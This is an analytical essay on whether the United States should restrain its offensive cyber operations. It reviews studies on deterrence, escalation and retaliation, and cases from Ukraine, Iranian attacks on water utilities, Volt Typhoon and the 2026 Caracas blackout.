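Most critics of American restraint complain that the United States is too slow to use its cyber weapons at all, and that its rivals have learned to expect little retaliation for an attack. Few critics want it to attack civilians.

### The case against restraint

McGhee (2016) made the complaint about slowness in *Liberating Cyber Offense*. McGhee, a military lawyer who had worked for the Air Force's cyber arm, imagined a commander who wants to disable a power plant that the enemy is using. The commander can probably send saboteurs, call in aircraft or fire a missile without asking anyone higher up. To hack the plant, the commander needs an order authorizing cyber operations, and the plant must already be on the list of cyber targets. Operators must also have mapped its network, and any other agency with an interest can object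 and stop the operation. The mapping can take weeks or months, while preparing an air strike takes days, hours or sometimes minutes.

So the commander bombs the plant. McGhee thought this perverse, because hackers could have switched the plant off and later back on, while the United States would probably pay to rebuild a bombed one. This is a serious objection to restraint, since rules that make hacking harder than bombing can leave civilians worse off. But it is an argument against special hurdles for cyber weapons, not for attacking a plant that the enemy's forces do not use. Faster approval would also remove only part of the delay, because someone still has to map the network.

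In 2018, Donald Trump made cyber operations easier to launch by giving the Secretary of Defense broad authority over them. The Secretary passed some of that authority down to US Cyber Command. Under General Paul Nakasone, the command adopted "persistent engagement", a strategy of continually disrupting hostile hackers on foreign networks. If excessive caution had emboldened America's rivals, they should have become more careful after that.

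In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Harding, Pusztaszeri and Dickson found a "total absence of deterrence" in cyberspace and blamed American hesitation. In June 2021, for example, President Biden told Moscow that 16 sectors of American infrastructure were off limits. Chinese and Iranian hackers later broke into some of those sectors, and the United States did little. When the Iranians got into water utilities in 2023, the Treasury sanctioned the Revolutionary Guard, which was already under heavy sanctions.

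Harding and colleagues would say that the new powers went largely unused. Another possible explanation is that using them does not deter anyone. Cyber Command knocked a Russian troll farm offline in 2018 to protect that year's elections, but the Kremlin suffered no real consequences. The *Playbook* covers no period of heavy American retaliation to compare with the quiet years, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

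"Waging Cyber War the American Way" also traces much of the hesitation to fear of retaliation. Presidents have held back because an enemy could strike targets such as the country's roughly 50,000 water utilities, which are mostly in local or private hands, many of them poorly defended. A president without moral objections would still face that risk.

Harding is one of the sharpest critics of American timidity, but she accepts the limit that mattered most to Gompert. In her January 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Defense through Offense*, she said that America's adversaries "control the escalation ladder", but she also wanted the government to declare that it refuses to target civilian critical infrastructure. It would respond severely to attacks on its own infrastructure, probably by economic or military means. Two months later, in CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really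 Mean?*, she called American moral restraints "right and proper", while conceding that they stop the United States from dominating a fight waged only by hacking.

She also makes a riskier proposal, that the government should assume any cyber attack on critical infrastructure is intended to be destructive. That may often be right for power grids, but if officials assumed it of every intrusion, they could mistake espionage for the start of a war.

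Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers*, puts more of the blame on law. He studied the United States, Britain and Germany and argued that legal and ethical limits put them at a disadvantage against authoritarian states, because lawyers, parliaments and the demand for proof of who attacked slow their responses. But he did not study any authoritarian states in comparable detail, so he cannot show that these limits cause the failure to deter. Identifying an attacker is difficult for any government, and an autocrat who retaliates against the wrong country also faces consequences. Like Harding, Eisenmann would keep the law. He recommends stronger defenses, international norms and a credible threat of military force.

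### What 272 operations show

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Valeriano and Jensen examined how cyber operations had worked in practice. The dataset they used contains 272 publicly documented operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Each operation counts once, even if it involved thousands of break-ins. They sorted the operations into espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic) and degradation (damaging or destroying a network or its functions). For each one, they asked whether the target had given anything up and whether it had retaliated through cyberspace within a year.

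Only 11 operations, or 4 percent, led to even a temporary political concession. In all 11 cases the attacker had also used other tools, such as sanctions, diplomacy or military threats. Targets retaliated by cyber means after 89 operations, about a third of the total, and 54 of those replies were low-level, such as defacing a website. Replies were rarely more severe than the original attack. Just under 15 percent of the operations were degradation operations.

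Valeriano and Jensen concluded that offense achieves little and that the United States should concentrate on defense, intelligence sharing and limited counterattacks. Their figures support Libicki's doubts about coercion. They found that a decade and a half of hacking produced 11 temporary concessions, which suggests that a campaign against an enemy's banks would be a poor way to end a war.

The figures are weaker evidence that restraint keeps the peace. They omit covert retaliation that never became public. Concessions are also a narrow measure of success, since a cyber operation may aim only to steal documents or switch off a radar for an hour. Harding could cite the same numbers to support her argument, because an attacker who faces no cyber reply two times out of three has little to fear. But the United States was less passive than she suggests. Of the 35 operations that drew a stronger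 reply, 25 involved American counterattacks against Russian or Chinese hacking.

The authors also warned that the 2018 policy could set off a spiral of escalation. They may yet be right, but the early evidence did not support them. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and instead allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence.

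### Answering without hacking back

Even if the United States needs to punish attacks on its civilians, it does not have to punish them in kind. Farrell and Glaser (2017) argued this from the logic of deterrence in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*. An adversary holds back if it is sure enough that retaliation will do it serious enough harm, and it should not much matter whether malware or a missile does that harm. The United States has no biological weapons, for instance, but has kept open the option of answering a biological attack with nuclear ones.

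On this reasoning, bombs and missiles are often a better threat than cyber weapons. Other governments can watch American forces train and fight, but they cannot see a cyber weapon, and the United States cannot safely test one on their networks. The damage from a cyber attack is also unpredictable. An attack that does too little makes the threat look empty, and one that spreads too far may provoke the escalation it was meant to prevent. The United States is also more exposed to cyber attack than many of its enemies, so it would be at a disadvantage in an exchange of cyber attacks.

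Farrell and Glaser then complicated their argument. They imagined a cyber attack that stops trading on the New York Stock Exchange for weeks, and an American missile strike that does equally costly damage to the business district of the attacker's capital without hurting anyone. The two are equal in effect, but Farrell and Glaser expected most governments to see the strike as a serious escalation. People notice boundaries such as the one between economic and physical damage, and expect others to notice them too. A kinetic reply to a cyber attack on military equipment would probably look less extreme.

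A threat to answer a cyber attack with force is more believable if the attack kills people or destroys property than if it freezes payments. The threat is also less believable against China than against Iran, because few people would expect an American president to bomb a nuclear power for shutting down a stock exchange.

Kinetic retaliation can also harm civilians. Farrell and Glaser listed the attacker's electric grid, refineries and pipelines among the possible targets. Bombing a grid would hurt the people who depend on it at least as much as hacking it would, and for longer. The retaliation would count as restraint in Gompert and Libicki's sense only if it hit military targets. Farrell and Glaser also thought the United States should probably pursue a norm against cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, even limited ones.

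### How Russia, Iran and China have fought

The 2015 and 2016 blackouts in Ukraine affected hundreds of thousands of people, and power returned within hours, whereas the *Playbook* describes Russian hackers "throwing millions into darkness." Neither blackout is known to have helped Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test. As the invasion began, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, run by the American company Viasat. The attack also cut off civilian customers elsewhere in Europe and disabled remote control of thousands of German wind turbines. Russia still failed to take Kyiv. In December 2023, hackers crippled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million subscribers without service, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the attack barely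 affected the armed forces, which had other ways to communicate.

Russia got little military benefit from ignoring American scruples in its cyberattacks on Ukraine. Harding and colleagues judge that its attacks on Ukrainian power, banking and communications have had limited success, and give much of the credit to defenses that Ukraine had built over a decade. Russia has also hit the country's infrastructure with missiles, which it would have had less need to do if its hackers could have kept the power off. Ukraine was unusually well prepared, though, so the same methods might work better elsewhere.

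Iran's attack on American water utilities was much cruder. The hackers looked for equipment made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, and got in through default passwords. They put a message on the screens of a water authority in Pennsylvania and disabled a pressure monitor in at least one system, so staff had to switch to manual operation. The water kept flowing, and Iran gained no military advantage.

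In a more serious case, China got into water, power, port and telecommunications systems on the American mainland and in Guam, through a group that American investigators call Volt Typhoon. The group has caused no known disruption, but Harding told Congress that in a Pacific war China could use this access to disrupt life around the bases from which American troops would deploy.

That plan is closer to American thinking than it sounds. A port that loads troop ships is a dual-use target, and a Chinese lawyer could defend an attack on its power supply in much the same words the Pentagon used in 2015 about "military-related critical infrastructure". Chinese military writers know that defenders can hardly tell preparation from attack, but Chinese hackers have entered American networks anyway. The United States has apparently done some pre-positioning too. *The New York Times* reported during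 Trump's first term that American hackers had got into Russia's power grid, perhaps intending the Russians to notice. As of September 2025, the United States had not used that access to cause damage. Harding and colleagues call American restraint "a preference, not a prohibition", and a Russian official who found the intruders would have had no reason to think it was more than a preference.

Threatening Chinese civilians probably would not get Volt Typhoon out of American ports. If China wants to slow an American deployment, ports that can keep working through an attack would do more to frustrate that plan than such threats would.

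### Calm periods and crises

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, tried to reconcile the record of little escalation with the fear that a cyber attack could start a war. They argued that the same cyber weapons can calm a dispute in ordinary times but inflame one when war seems near.

In calmer times, a cyber attack gives a leader a way to act without killing people. Healey and Jervis call this "pressure release", and their clearest example is Trump's decision on Iran in 2019. They found no case of a state responding to another state's cyber attack with physical force. The governments that NotPetya hit responded by jointly condemning Russia.

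They were less confident about the future. Hacking has become steadily more aggressive, and a miscalculation could by itself cause a crisis, a mechanism they call the "spark". Cyber Command's forerunner had 25 people in 1998, while the command's operational forces alone had 6,200 by 2018. Each side tends to see only the other's part in this escalation. Iran, for instance, had used its hackers almost entirely against dissidents until Stuxnet, then hurried to build a force that could strike abroad.

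The greatest danger comes in a crisis that starts for other reasons. States that believe war is coming will accept risks they avoided before, and Healey and Jervis feared that they would also hurry to attack first. A hidden flaw in the enemy's software may be gone next week, so a state that plans to exploit it must act quickly or lose the chance. James Miller, once the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told them that the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". A country that boasts of its offense while neglecting its defense adds to the danger, because it gives its enemies both a reason to fear it and an opportunity to disarm it.

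Healey and Jervis had no recent great-power crisis to study, so they relied on Cold War theory and on what officials seem to believe. But their argument supports the Rabkins' point that military networks may be more dangerous targets than civilian ones. In a crisis over Taiwan, command networks and satellites would be the tempting first targets, and leaving Chinese banks alone would not reduce the temptation to attack those systems.

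Sparing civilians would help more after the first shots, when networks that neither side had attacked could serve as the firebreak Gompert and Saunders wanted. Harding would have officials presume that a proposed cyber operation should go ahead unless someone proves it too risky. This more permissive approach suits ordinary peacetime competition better than the first days of such a crisis.

### American practice and the blackout in Caracas

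For years, the American operations that became public had narrow targets. The United States hacked the Islamic State's propaganda and communications, the Russian troll farm, and the computers that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers. None of these killed anyone, and they did little or no damage to property.

By 2025 officials were talking more openly about acting first. In May that year, the senior American cyber strategist Emily Goldman told a NATO conference that the United States wanted to constrain its opponents' options "before they act", according to *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI.

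On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had been "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the force. Former officials and security experts told Axios that the outage looked like the work of military hackers (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026).

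The evidence suggests that physical damage, rather than hacking, caused the blackout during the Caracas operation. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of damage at three or more electrical substations, including holes from heavy machine guns. Grid engineers and military experts who reviewed them said this damage alone could account for the blackout. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said her team saw no general blackout and that the areas that lost power were dark for a couple of hours. Experts consider that more typical of broken equipment than of hacking. Hackers may still have cut the power briefly before the missiles arrived, or studied the grid beforehand to find its weak points. But neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that a cyber attack caused the outage, so that explanation is not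 established.

If hackers did cut the power, the operation would meet some of the standards in Gompert and Libicki's earlier writing and fail others. It supported a military mission and lasted only hours, much like Libicki's example of blinding an air defense system while aircraft pass. The president decided to raid a foreign capital, so political leaders were in control. But Gompert's pledge, though meant for China, allowed attacks on civilian grids only in retaliation, and Venezuela had not attacked an American grid. Planners who followed that limit would have hacked the radars instead of the grid.

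If gunfire and missiles caused the blackout, a standard for cyber war does not cover it, although residents lost power either way. McGhee has a point here, because hackers could have restored the power after the helicopters left, while engineers had to repair the substations. An American rule that protected the grid from hackers but not from machine guns would not have helped Caracas.

In March the White House listed the raid among its successes in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), boasting that it had left adversaries "blind and uncomprehending". The strategy also declared that the United States would not confine its responses to cyberspace. Farrell and Glaser had recommended keeping that option open. The strategy promises to act in line with American values, but unlike the Pentagon's 2015 strategy it mentions neither a doctrine of restraint nor the law of armed conflict.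 The omission does not change what the law requires of American forces, but it gives other governments fewer stated commitments to hold Washington to.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy, so the change may be more in tone than substance. The strategy looks weaker on defense. It promises to harden power, water, banking and hospitals, but Harding wrote that the administration had "gutted" the agency responsible for helping them. Uren (2026), in a newsletter carried by Lawfare, asked whether aggressive offense could make up for "lukewarm defensive efforts". The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*, expected American military action in Venezuela and Iran to bring more cyber attacks on the United States, because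 countries that cannot match its conventional forces have good reason to retaliate where it is weak.
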